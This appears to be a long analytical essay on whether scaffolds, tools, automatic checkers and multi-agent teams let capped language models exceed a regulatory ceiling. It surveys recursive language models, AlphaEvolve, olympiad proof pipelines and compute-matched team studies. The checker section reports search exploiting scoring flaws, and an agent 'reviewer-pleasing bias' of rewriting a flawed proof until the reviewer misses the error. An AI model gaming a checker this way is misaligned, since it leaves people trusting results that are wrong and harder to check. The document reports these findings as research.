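The argument goes back to Alan Turing, who in 1936 described a machine with a fixed table of rules and an unlimited paper tape. At each step, the machine reads one symbol from the tape and follows the rule for that symbol and its current state, one of a finite number. The rule determines which symbol to write, which way to move and which state comes next. Turing proved that one such machine can imitate any other, given a description of the other machine on its tape.

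A language model can replace the table. The scaffold sends it the current state and symbol, the model returns the three parts of the rule, and the scaffold updates the tape. If the model always returns the correct entry, the system can carry out any computation a computer can, however short the context window.

This implies almost nothing about how capable the system is in practice. The model only has to look up entries in a small table, which a few lines of ordinary code can also do, so the theorem applies to weak and strong models alike. Somebody also has to write the program on the tape, and unlimited tape does not help a model that cannot work out what to write. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the process is fast or reliable either. At one call per second, a billion steps would take more than 30 years, while a laptop does them in about a second. The model's errors would also add up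 unless the scaffold corrected them.

The *recursive language model* of Zhang and colleagues uses external memory more practically. The scaffold stores the user's input as a variable in a Python session and at first gives the model only the text's length, its opening and instructions for accessing it. The model writes code that searches the text, splits it and sends the pieces to other model calls, in a loop if necessary. The code stores the answers in further variables. Only a short extract of anything the code prints enters the model's context window, so the window does not fill up.

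*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) analyses a related design, in which the model opens a separate context for each subproblem and returns only the answer, without its working notes. Similarly, each call in the Towers of Hanoi experiment received the latest position but not the earlier moves.

Zhang and colleagues tested their scaffold on GPT-5, whose context window holds 272,000 tokens, and used the smaller GPT-5-mini for most of the extra calls. In the table, the first task's questions require evidence from several of 1,000 documents. The second task's questions are about a long list in which nearly every line matters, and the third's are about pairs of entries in such a list. Scores are out of 100.

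| GPT-5 with | 1,000 documents (6–11 million tokens) | Long list (131,000 tokens) | Pairs of entries (32,000 tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scaffold | 0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Stored text and code | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| The same, plus model calls | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| The same, with calls nested up to three deep | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

The 1,000 documents are 22 to 40 times too long for GPT-5's context window, so the bare model scored zero. Storing the text outside the model and letting the model write code brought most of the gain, and recursive calls added only a few points. OpenCode, a general coding agent, did slightly better still (94.0) when it had the documents in a file. The important change was therefore access to an external store rather than recursion.

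In the question about pairs, the list fits easily into the context window, so GPT-5 failed for another reason, probably the amount of work. A list of 1,000 entries has about 500,000 pairs, far too many to go through in a single answer, but a program can store a judgement about each entry and then compare all the pairs. Nested calls helped a good deal here, though the test has only 20 questions.

Qwen3-Coder, a weaker open-weight model, gained less from the same memory. It scored 46.0 on the 1,000 documents with the code-only version, about half of GPT-5's result. Nested calls lowered its scores on some tasks. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the model's frequent syntax errors, which nested calls multiply.

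A little training can help a model get more from its memory. The researchers trained the much smaller Qwen3-8B on 1,000 records of a larger model using the scaffold on tasks unrelated to the tests. Its performance with the scaffold improved by a median of 28%. A regulator who examined only the bare model could easily miss that improvement. Limiting the length of the context window would not prevent it, since the scaffold exists to get around such limits.

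### Does borrowed skill count towards the cap?

Suppose a regulator caps AI at the level of human experts, and a developer gives a capped model access to Stockfish or AlphaFold. Both programs were superhuman at their narrow tasks before the cap existed. It is not obvious whether the developer has broken the rule.

The case against counting tool use as exceeding the ceiling is that human experts use these tools too. Grandmasters prepare with engines, and structural biologists use AlphaFold, so it would be odd to compare a model that has a tool with an expert who doesn't. If both can use an engine, a capped model and a grandmaster choose moves about equally well, because neither can do better than copy the engine's recommendation. O'Brien and colleagues similarly argue that where a search tool can supply the missing knowledge, the model probably adds little, because a person could use the search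 tool directly. On this view, the model has exceeded the ceiling only if it does more with a tool than an expert could.

The case for saying yes starts with the cap's purpose, which is to make safety measures sufficient. Guards and monitors have to deal with everything the deployed system can do, whichever component supplies the skill. A system that finds software flaws at a superhuman rate is just as hard to contain if the skill comes from an old scanning program.

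A model can also get more out of a tool than a person with the same access. An expert typically masters a few specialist programs and needs time to interpret each result, while a model can operate many more and pass results from one to the next without a pause. James Zou, who led the Virtual Lab project, says that its agents have held hundreds of research discussions by the time he has had his morning coffee. Many people who could download a specialist program would not know how to use it. Kim and colleagues count it as a benefit that the Virtual Lab could open advanced protein design to institutions without such expertise. The same help would be valuable to someone who had so far lacked the knowledge to do harm. In such cases, the argument that the person could have used the tool directly is weak, because it holds only if they understand what the tool returns.

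A chess engine does the whole job for its user, so chess makes the first answer look stronger than it is. Most tools do only part of a job, and the result then depends on who chooses the question, combines the outputs and notices the errors. A capped model may do this better or worse than an expert. An expert with the same tools is still a better baseline than an expert without them, but the comparison has to allow for speed and for the number of tools in use. A model that matches the expert on each design but produces a thousand times as many has exceeded the expert in volume.

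If the cap is set by what experts can do with tools, it also rises whenever someone releases a better narrow program, even though no regulator has decided to raise it. Exempting only tools that existed before a fixed date would prevent this, but the exemption would not cover a chess engine that the model writes for itself, even one that plays no better than Stockfish.

The chess model that Bhaskar and colleagues built fits neither answer well. Its chess knowledge comes largely from Leela, an existing network that they left unchanged. But the language model reads Leela's internal signals, while a human player can use only Leela's moves and evaluations. No expert can use the tool that way, so the developer cannot compare the model with an equally equipped human. Under a rule that exempts narrow tools, the regulator would have to decide whether this is a weak model with a permitted tool or a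 single model that plays at grandmaster level.

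## Can search against an automatic checker reach results the model alone cannot?

A tool can also judge a model's answers instead of supplying them. In *generate-and-test*, a model proposes many candidate answers and a *checker* identifies the good ones. The checker may be a program, a proof assistant, an experiment or another model. In the stronger versions, the scaffold then returns the best candidates to the model to improve on, and repeats the cycle. A checker can pick out a right answer that the model gives once in a thousand attempts, whereas voting on small steps works only when the right answer is the most common one.

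### What a checker adds

If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, the probability that 5,000 attempts include at least one right answer is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.3%. If nobody can recognise a right answer, picking an attempt at random still succeeds only one time in 1,000. A perfect checker finds a right answer whenever there is one, so with it the same model solves the problem about 99.3% of the time.

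Most checkers make mistakes, and even rare ones matter. If *p* is the share of attempts that are right, and the checker accepts all of those plus a fraction *f* of the wrong ones, then an accepted answer is right with probability

*p* / (*p* + *f*(1 − *p*))

If the model is right once in 1,000 attempts (*p*) and the checker accepts one in 100 wrong answers (*f*), only 9% of accepted answers are right. Raising that to 99% requires a checker that accepts at most about one wrong answer in 100,000. The harder the problem is for the model, the more accurate the checker has to be. Extra attempts make it more likely that the checker accepts something, but they don't make the accepted answer more likely to be right.

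Feeding the best candidates back to the model can help much more than making extra attempts. If a solution needs 15 separate improvements, and the model has a one in 100 chance of proposing each one in a given attempt, a single attempt contains all 15 with probability 10⁻³⁰. No realistic number of independent attempts would succeed. If the checker can score each improvement, the scaffold can keep every one as it appears, and the search takes about 330 attempts on average. This works only if the score rises with partial progress, because a checker that reports only success or failure gives the same result for a candidate with 14 of the improvements as for one with none.

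### Searching for better programs

Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) was an early success of this kind. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues) applied it to the *cap set problem*, which resembles the card game Set. Each card has *n* features, each with three possible values. Three cards form a line if, on every feature, they are all the same or all different. The problem is to find the largest collection of cards with no line. With eight features there are 6,561 cards, and the largest known collection before FunSearch had 496.

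FunSearch had the model write a short program that gives every card a priority, rather than propose a collection directly. A fixed routine, written by the researchers, then went through the cards in order of priority and added each one that didn't complete a line. The program's score was the size of the resulting collection. The first program gave every card the same priority. After that, each prompt contained two earlier programs, with the better one second, and the model wrote the next version. The scaffold kept several separate populations of programs to stop the search from settling too early on one approach, and it regularly replaced the weakest populations with copies from the strongest.

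The search used Codey, a fast Google model for writing code. It drew about a million samples and found a collection of 512 cards. Because the result was a readable program, the researchers could also learn from it. On a related problem about how fast cap sets grow with *n*, they noticed a symmetry in one of the programs and restricted the next search to symmetric solutions. FunSearch raised the lower bound from 2.2180 to 2.2184 by itself and to 2.2202 with that restriction, so most of the gain depended on a human observation.

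AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), the successor to FunSearch, can rewrite whole files of several hundred lines, while FunSearch changed one function of 10 to 20 lines. It uses Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is fast, to generate many suggestions and Gemini 2.0 Pro to generate occasional better ones. Each prompt contains earlier programs and their scores, and the models respond with edits. The scaffold applies the edits, runs the new program, scores it and stores it for later prompts. AlphaEvolve needs thousands of samples, compared with millions for FunSearch.

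AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications of single numbers. The school method takes 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying it twice gives 49 for the 4 × 4 case. The researchers gave AlphaEvolve a standard optimisation program that searches for multiplication methods, and AlphaEvolve found the 48-multiplication method by improving that program through 15 successive changes. Each version's score included the share of random starting points from which the program reached its best result, so a change could raise the score without setting a new record.

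In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* (2025), the computer scientist Ernest Davis doubts that the result matters much. He points out that one multiplication of complex numbers takes three multiplications of real ones, so the new method may be slower than Strassen's for matrices of real numbers. For very large matrices, researchers already know methods that are far better in theory but completely impractical. Novikov and colleagues note that some methods with fewer than 49 multiplications already existed, but these cannot be applied repeatedly to larger matrices. The record is therefore narrow, but it is still good evidence about search, because mathematicians had tried to beat 49 for 56 years and anyone can verify the answer by arithmetic.

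Novikov and colleagues also tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%. Davis objects that they published only the problems where it set a record, and that they did not report how much human time and computing each attempt took. Without those figures, it is hard to tell how much of the success came from choosing suitable problems.

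Davis also saw little reason to expect AlphaEvolve to be useful in science outside mathematics. Its record since then suggests that he was too pessimistic, although most of the evidence comes from its developer. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a review of the system's first year, reports that it helped mathematicians solve some problems posed by Paul Erdős. The review also says that the system improved a model that corrects DNA sequencing errors, reducing errors in detecting genetic variants by 30%, and suggested circuits for a quantum processor with a tenth of the previous error. A computer could score the candidates in all these scientific uses, so they extend the method to new subjects but don't remove its need for a checker.

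The method is also available outside Google. Google made AlphaEvolve generally available to its cloud customers in July 2026, according to an update to a post by Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025). *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that matches or beats AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks and performs well with open-weight models. A regulator could not count on keeping this kind of scaffold from people who already have a capable model.

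### When a model checks the proof

A proof in ordinary mathematical language has no simple score, but a model can read it and look for mistakes. Huang and Yang (2025) used this approach in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* on the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. The model writes a solution and tries to improve it. Then, with different instructions, it acts as a verifier and lists the errors and gaps it finds. The model revises the proof to address them, and the cycle repeats. The scaffold accepts a proof only if it passes the verifier five times. The models had no web search, code or other tools.

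The pipeline solved five of the six problems with each of three models. Huang and Yang compare this with tests by MathArena, an independent evaluation project, in which each model wrote 32 solutions per problem and chose the one it rated highest. A single attempt would probably have scored lower. MathArena also tested the pipeline on a 2025 contest for university students, comparing it with the model alone.

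| Contest | Model | Without the pipeline | With the pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| School olympiad | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.6% (best of 32) | 5 of 6 problems |
| School olympiad | Grok-4 | 21.4% (best of 32) | 5 of 6 problems |
| School olympiad | GPT-5 | 38.1% (best of 32) | 5 of 6 problems |
| University contest | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.7% (model alone) | 94.5% |

The university result would have placed third among 434 human contestants, while the model alone would have come 92nd. This is stronger evidence than the olympiad result because outsiders ran the test. The olympiad baselines aren't multiples of one sixth, so they must include partial marks or averages. The two columns are therefore not on quite the same scale, but the gap between them is too large for that to explain.

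Some of the gain came from letting the model reason for longer, as well as from checking. Gemini 2.5 Pro can use at most 32,768 reasoning tokens per call, and Huang and Yang found that it nearly always used them all on its first attempt. Each later call gave it up to 32,768 more. A developer could also let the model reason for longer by raising the limit.

Research problems are harder to solve and to check. Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark run by the research organisation Epoch AI with funding from OpenAI. According to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), by a mathematician who wrote some of the Tier 4 problems, the tier's problems are meant to be ones a professional would work on or give to a collaborator or an exceptionally gifted graduate student.

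Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues (2026) tested a Google multi-agent system on this tier in *AI co-mathematician*. A coordinator divides each problem among several lines of work, which can include searching the literature, writing code and attempting proofs. Coding agents cannot declare a program finished until it passes its tests and a reviewer agent approves it. A written report is final only when all its reviewers agree.

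The system solved 23 of 48 problems, or 48%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model it is based on, scored 19%, or about nine problems. Epoch AI entered the problems itself, so the developers could not see them. But the system had up to 48 hours per problem and no limit on model calls, while Epoch AI normally gives a model a Python interpreter and a fixed number of tokens. The system could also call Gemini Deep Think, a stronger reasoning system, so Gemini 3.1 Pro may not have been its best component.

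Zheng and colleagues give examples from another set of research problems that suggest where the gains came from. On a tiling problem, the system turned the question into a form that a standard logic program could solve, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Deep Think both attempted a purely theoretical solution. On a combinatorics problem, the reviewers found several logical errors, similar to ones the other models had made, and the system corrected them. The first gain came from tools and only the second from checking. The overall score does not show how common each kind was.

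Four months later, GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, scored 97.6% on a corrected version of the problem set, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The scores are not directly comparable, because the problems had changed and the co-mathematician ran without Epoch AI's usual limit on tokens. Still, a better model may have raised the score by more than the scaffold did. If a cap kept developers from building such a model, better scaffolds would be one of the main ways left to improve results.

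### Where the method stops

Many fields have no fast, automatic checker. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that AlphaEvolve cannot work on problems that require manual experiments. The Virtual Lab produced its 92 nanobody designs within days, but people then had to make and test them. If only one design in 1,000 worked, testing 92 would have had about a 9% chance of finding a success. Checking is even harder in business strategy and public policy, where it may take years to learn whether a proposal was good, and people may still disagree.

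In mathematics, the checker can be a *proof assistant* such as Lean, a program that verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language. It removes the need to trust a model's judgement, but only where someone has already written the necessary definitions and theorems in that language. It also gives little indication of how close a failed proof came to working. Romera-Paredes and colleagues excluded theorem proving from FunSearch's scope because they did not see how to give an incomplete proof a useful score.

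A checker that takes little compute to run may also give high scores to candidates that don't solve the problem. Search finds whatever raises the score, including flaws in how the checker calculates it. If one candidate in a million solves the problem and one in 10,000 exploits such a flaw, about 99% of the candidates that the checker accepts will be exploits. A larger search doesn't help, because it finds more of both in the same proportion.

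Novikov and colleagues took several precautions against this. A matrix method that is only approximately right could score well numerically, so their checker rounds its entries to whole or half numbers before testing it. When they used AlphaEvolve to speed up part of Gemini's training, they held back half of the test cases to see whether the improvement carried over to new ones. They tested another piece of code automatically on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that it was correct for every possible input. Random tests alone would have been weak evidence, because a program that fails on one input in a million passes 1,000 random tests 99.9% of the time.

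Writing a good checker can therefore take more skill than running the search. Google DeepMind's announcement of its system, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), reports that most of the mathematical experiments took a few hours to set up. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people who used AlphaEvolve, reports that experts spent many months finding the constraints and scoring rules that led it to valid solutions. The setup time probably depends on the problem. Counting the cards in a cap set takes a few lines of code, but specifying everything an engineer wants from a chip takes much more work.

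Model-based checkers apply to far more subjects, but they may miss the same errors that the generator makes. Huang and Yang found that their verifier rarely missed a serious error and that running it again usually caught those it did miss, but they did not measure its error rate. If the verifier misses a flaw 10% of the time, independently on each run, a bad proof passes five checks once in 100,000 attempts. But if 1% of bad proofs contain only flaws that the verifier never detects, at least 1% will pass however often it runs. On a problem that the model solves once in 1,000 attempts, at most about 9% of the accepted proofs would then be right.

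Repeated revision can make this worse. Zheng and colleagues describe a "reviewer-pleasing bias", in which an agent that cannot repair an argument keeps rewriting it until the reviewer no longer finds the error. The argument is still wrong, and it is now harder for people to check. They say this is rare. Sometimes the reviewer never approves, and the agents keep revising while their reasoning gets worse.

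One of the system's successes also depended on a human checker. The mathematician Marc Lackenby gave the system an open question in group theory. It wrote a proof, which a reviewer agent correctly rejected because of a gap. Lackenby read the rejected proof, saw that its strategy was very clever and realised he could fill the gap. Without him, the system would have treated a nearly complete solution as a failure.

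### Did the model already have the ability?

One objection to all these results is that search only brings out an ability the model already had. The model wrote every line of the winning program or proof, and the checker only picked it out. Huang and Yang take this view of their own work, describing their pipeline as converting the models' "latent capabilities" into rigorous proofs. If they are right, the system has not exceeded its model, and the earlier tests underestimated what the model could do.

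Taken literally, the objection implies that a language model already has the ability to write any proof, because it gives almost every possible text some tiny probability. The same would be true of a program that types random letters. The objection is informative only if it means that the model can produce the answer in a feasible number of attempts. That version is testable, because it predicts that many independent attempts by the model, with the same checker and computing budget but no feedback, should do about as well as the full search.

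Novikov and colleagues ran a test close to this one. They gave the models the same starting program every time, instead of the best programs found so far, and compared the results with the full system's at equal computing budgets. The version without feedback did clearly worse on both matrix multiplication and a sphere-packing problem. The full system therefore did more than select from what the models would have written anyway. Each round of scores gave the models new information about the problem, and later programs built on it.

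The models contributed too. AlphaEvolve also did worse when it used only a small model. Romera-Paredes and colleagues describe FunSearch's model as a source of varied programs with "occasionally interesting ideas" and say it makes little use of the details of the problem. But *Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) notes that the FunSearch team could not find the same sets with random changes to programs, a logic solver or a different language model. The failure with a different language model seems to conflict with the team's remark that the choice of model made little difference.

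The two readings therefore fit different systems. In the olympiad pipeline, the same model wrote and checked the proofs, and it received no outside feedback on whether they were correct. Everything in the final proof came from the model, so it makes sense to call the ability latent. In FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, the checker supplied independent information, and the results went beyond what the models produced without feedback. The AI co-mathematician is harder to classify because it combined tools, literature and reviewers, and Zheng and colleagues did not publish a comparison with independent attempts using the same resources.

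The distinction affects how a regulator should test a model under a cap. If the ability is latent, an examiner can find it by giving the model many attempts and enough time, and grading the answers well. If the ability depends on feedback, it won't appear in any number of independent attempts, and the examiner has to run the whole search. The result then also depends on which checkers exist, so a model that passed the test one year could exceed the cap the next because somebody had written a better checker.

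## Do teams of models outperform their best member?

The AI co-mathematician scored more than twice as high as its underlying model, but it also used far more computing, so the score doesn't show how much its agents gained from working together. A *compute-matched comparison* gives a team and a single agent the same total computing budget. In the largest test of this kind, teams did much better than a single agent on some tasks and much worse on others, and on average the two performed about equally.

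### Four ways to organise a team

In an *independent* team, several agents attempt the task without communicating, and a final step combines their outputs. A *centralised* team has an orchestrator, which hands out subtasks, reads the results and may order another round of work. In a *decentralised* team, the agents debate one another's answers for several rounds without an orchestrator. A *hybrid* team has an orchestrator but also lets the other agents exchange messages directly.

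If each of *n* agents takes up to *k* steps, an independent team makes about *nk* model calls. Centralised and decentralised teams can make that many in every round. A single agent keeps everything it has found in one context window, while an agent in a team gets the others' findings only through their messages. A team can work in parallel and check its own results, but it loses information and uses part of its budget for coordination.

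### A controlled comparison

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared all four structures with a single agent on six benchmarks. The study used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the newest being GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. One model was no longer available for two benchmarks, which left 260 combinations of model, structure and benchmark. Prompts, tools and computing budgets were the same throughout.

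The table gives the single agent's average success rate and the relative change when a team took over.

| Task | Single agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |
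| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |

Decentralised teams did best on web research (+9.2%) and office tasks (+5.6%). Averaged over all benchmarks and structures, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents.

The financial tasks divide naturally into subtasks. A single agent searched the news and then company filings, but explored neither in much depth. A centralised team gave regulatory news, filings and business operations to different agents, and the orchestrator combined their findings. This raised the success rate from 34.9% with the single agent to 63.1% with the team.

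In Minecraft, each step depends on the one before. A single agent made a stone wall in three steps: it looked up the recipe, moved the blocks into place and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to the recipe, a second to the inventory, which every agent could already see, and a third to crafting. The recipe and inventory agents sent extra messages but did no useful work.

Kim and colleagues also report that extra agents tend to stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The results in the table roughly fit this, with exceptions on both sides of the threshold. Decentralised teams did better than the single agent on office tasks, where it already scored 62.9%, and centralised teams did worse than it on command-line work, where it scored 34.4%.

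In the regression behind the 45% figure, each extra agent helps less as the single agent's score rises, and the estimated benefit reaches zero at 45%. That point depends partly on an effect of team size that isn't statistically distinguishable from zero, so the true threshold could be well above or below 45%.

The 260 results also come from only six benchmarks. After Kim and colleagues adjust for this, the clearest remaining finding is that systems score higher on tasks where single agents score higher. This is unsurprising and doesn't show that the benefit of extra agents shrinks. The regression term that would show this does not survive the adjustment.

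They found that the threshold correctly predicted whether teams would help in 15 of 16 cases (94%) on the software and command-line benchmarks. The final regression also used data from those benchmarks, so this test is not fully independent. The journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), calls the threshold "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle".

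A capped model will score low on the tasks that the cap is meant to keep out of reach. Those scores fall below the threshold, where teams may still help. The threshold therefore helps a developer decide whether to pay for a team, but it gives a regulator little assurance that teams of capped models will stay under the cap.

Another prominent result is that independent teams amplify errors by a factor of 17.2 and centralised teams by a factor of 4.4. These factors estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause, based on the text the agents produce, and do not count failed tasks. Measured by failed tasks, the factor is only about 1.1 to 1.3. Independent teams failed 63.0% of the time on average, compared with 53.4% for single agents and 53.7% for centralised teams.

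Central checking did catch some mistakes. In 15.8% to 25.2% of cases, single agents left out a relevant fact they had already established, compared with 8.3% for centralised teams. The independent teams had no comparable safeguard, because their final step joined the agents' outputs without comparing them or voting. Their poor results therefore aren't evidence against systems that vote on every step, such as the one that solved the Towers of Hanoi.

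### What equal budgets leave out

A compute-matched test shows whether a developer should spend a fixed compute budget on one agent or several, but a regulator needs to know the most that a system of capped models could do with any amount of compute a developer might buy. A cap on models does not limit that amount, so a team that does worse than a single agent with equal compute might still exceed the cap with ten times as much.

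The token budgets in the controlled comparison were also small. Systems used an average of 4,800 tokens of reasoning per trial, less than a sixth of what the olympiad pipeline allowed in a single call. A hybrid team took about 44 turns per task and a single agent about seven, so an average budget gave the team 108 tokens per turn and the single agent 667. Kim and colleagues conclude that beyond three or four agents, each agent has too few tokens to reason with, but a developer who can pay for more tokens doesn't face that limit.

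The systems' token budgets may not have matched as closely as intended. Single agents and hybrid teams succeeded about equally often (46.6% and 45.2%), but single agents had five times as many successes per token, so the hybrid teams must have used about five times as many tokens. Perhaps the systems shared the same maximum and the single agents usually stopped early. If so, the hybrid teams did slightly worse despite using more tokens, which strengthens the case against them on these tasks but doesn't show how they would perform with a very large budget.

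Anthropic's Research feature is a team with a much larger budget. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (Anthropic, 2025) describes it as using several Claude agents to explore complex topics. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents*, Claude Opus 4 coordinates Claude Sonnet 4 agents that search in parallel. In Anthropic's internal tests, this team outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. Sonnet 4 is generally weaker than Opus 4, so the team outperformed its best member.

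The team used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. An agent that searches the web also uses more tokens than a chat, so this figure doesn't measure how many more the team used than the single agent it beat. ZenML's *Building production multi-agent research systems with Claude*, a summary of Anthropic's account, reports that token use explained 80% of the variation in performance. Much of the gain may therefore have come from reading and reasoning more, with the team serving as a way to use many tokens quickly. The best teams' 9.2% gain in the compute-matched web research also supports this explanation, though the models and questions were different.

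Anthropic's result is still relevant to a cap, whichever explanation is right, because the developer got a much better system without changing either model. But if extra computing explains most of the gain, limiting the number of agents would achieve little, since a developer could use the same amount of computing on fewer agents that work for longer.

### Small models against a larger one

Some proposals would limit models by size instead of by test scores. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (Żywot, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a team can make up for a fourfold difference in size. It compared a team built from the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, a family of open-weight models, to a single agent built from the 32-billion-parameter version.

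The team had an orchestrator and three sub-agents, one each for searching the web, running code and reading files. The sub-agents reported only to the orchestrator. Both single agents in the table had the same tools, and they and the orchestrator had reasoning switched on. Scores are percentages of correct answers.

| System | Tasks with tools (GAIA) | Science (GPQA) | Competition mathematics (AIME) | Linked facts (MuSiQue) | Expert exam (HLE) |
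|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One 8-billion agent | 21.8 | 45.5 | 40.0 | 13.0 | 3.0 |
| Team of 8-billion agents | 23.0 | 58.6 | 55.0 | 14.0 | 4.0 |
| One 32-billion agent | 23.0 | 60.1 | 45.0 | 15.0 | 6.5 |

The small team tied with the larger model on GAIA, beat it on AIME and trailed it on the other three tests. All the AIME scores are multiples of one sixtieth, so the team's lead there was probably six answers out of 60, which could be chance. These results are therefore weak evidence for the paper's claim that small teams can outperform much larger models, but the team did come close on most of the tests.

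The team scored 13 points higher in science and 15 points higher in mathematics than a single 8-billion-parameter agent using the same model and tools. The single agent reread its whole history at every turn and used about 19,500 tokens per question. The team's orchestrator worked from a short summary, and the team used fewer than 12,000 tokens. The summary may explain part of the team's gain, and a developer could give one to a single agent too.

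Most of the benefit depended on letting the orchestrator reason before it acted. When neither the orchestrator nor the sub-agents reasoned, the team scored only 42.4 in science and 20.0 in mathematics. Letting just the sub-agents reason made little difference. When the orchestrator reasoned, the size of the sub-agents hardly mattered. The team scored 23.0 on GAIA with 1.7-billion-parameter sub-agents and 23.6 with 32-billion-parameter ones. Żywot and colleagues conclude that planning limits such teams more than execution does.

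NTT Research's *Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?* also found that groups did better when GPT-5.4, a stronger reasoning model, made the final decision. But Kim and colleagues found that in centralised teams doing web research, strong sub-agents mattered more than a strong orchestrator. With Anthropic's models, teams with a weak orchestrator and strong sub-agents succeeded on 42% of tasks, compared with 32% for teams in which every member was strong.

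The division of work may explain the disagreement. In the Qwen3 team, the sub-agents mostly fetched pages, ran programs or opened files, and the orchestrator did the reasoning. In the web research, the sub-agents probably had to decide which leads to follow. A regulator couldn't rely on capping only the orchestrator or only the sub-agents without knowing which makes the difficult decisions.

### When combining answers adds anything

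*Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan, 2026) uses a simple mathematical model to study how several copies of one AI model could produce outputs that a single copy can't. It treats an output as a list of amounts, such as the numbers of theoretical papers, experimental papers and surveys in a reading list. The system's designer steers each copy with a reward, but can reward only broad features. The copies can also produce only certain mixtures.

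Suppose the designer wants ten papers, half theoretical and half experimental, and can reward only theoretical and experimental content. A survey counts as 0.6 of each. Five papers of each kind score 5 for theory and 5 for experiments, but ten surveys score 6 and 6. However the designer weights the two scores, the surveys get a higher reward than the mix, so a single model won't return the mix. The designer can get it by using two copies of the model with different rewards. One returns only theoretical papers, the other returns only experimental ones, and the scaffold takes five from each. Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan call this *support expansion*, because the combined output contains more kinds of content than either copy's output.

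In *feasibility expansion*, the combined output is one that the model can't produce at all. Suppose that in any list of references the model writes, at least one in ten is invented. If two copies of the model each write a list, joining the lists leaves the rate at one in ten or higher, but keeping only the references that appear in both can lower it further, provided that the copies invent different ones.

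*Binding set contraction* combines outputs that are each at some limit of what the model can do into one that is not at a limit. For example, a list that leans as far towards a topic as the model can go may be combined with one that leans as far away from it to make a balanced list.

Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan prove that a way of combining outputs can yield something new only if it does at least one of these three things. Doing one isn't always enough, so they also give stronger conditions that determine exactly when it is. They construct examples of all three with OpenAI models on a small task of writing reference lists.

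Only feasibility expansion lets a system exceed its model's own limits. The other two get around the limits of the designer's prompts, so an examiner who could prompt the model more precisely would get the same outputs without a team. Producing the combined reading list is therefore a latent ability of the model, while producing the list with fewer invented references is a new one.

This theory leaves out how much computing the team uses. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (Liu, Kong and Pei, 2026) studies when a team beats the best single agent on the same computing budget. On yes-or-no questions, an agent with *bias* μ is right with probability (1 + μ)/2, so a bias of zero is chance. Giving one agent *x* times as much computing multiplies its bias by about *x* to the power β. The same budget could instead run a tree of agents. The agents at the bottom answer the question,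 and each node above takes a majority vote of those below it. If the bias of a tree of *N* agents grows as *N* to the power *s*, the tree does better than the single agent when *s* is greater than β, at least until the tree's accuracy levels off.

When errors are independent and messages arrive intact, a majority vote of three agents multiplies a small bias by 1.5. Each layer triples the number of agents, so *s* is ln 1.5 / ln 3, or about 0.37. The table shows the result for an agent that is right 55% of the time and a budget 27 times as large.

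| Use of the larger budget | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One agent, β = 0.2 | 59.7% |
| One agent, β = 0.5 | 76.0% |
| Tree of 27 agents, independent errors | 66.4% |
| The same tree, error correlation of 0.5 | 59.7% |
| The same tree, independent errors, one message in five misread | 53.6% |

The tree beats an agent that gains little from extra computing and loses to one that gains a lot. Correlated errors shrink the tree's advantage. Misread messages can do more damage. If more than one in six is misread, every layer weakens the signal, and a deep enough tree does no better than chance.

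Liu and colleagues also show that a tree is worthwhile only because context windows are limited, since a single aggregator that could read every agent's message would do at least as well. They tested their predictions only in simulations that follow the theory's assumptions, so these exponents explain how a team can fail but don't predict a real team's score.

Real models' errors are often correlated, and using different models doesn't necessarily prevent this, as their shared wrong answers about Colombian law showed. Kim and colleagues tested 13 mixtures of stronger and weaker models on web research. Centralised mixed teams scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams of only the stronger model, and decentralised ones scored 2.0 points higher. Kim and colleagues attribute most of that small gain to the stronger model in each mixture. Diversity helps only if the added models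 are right where the others are wrong, and weaker models often fail on the same questions as stronger ones, as well as on questions the stronger ones get right.

### Agents that do not cooperate

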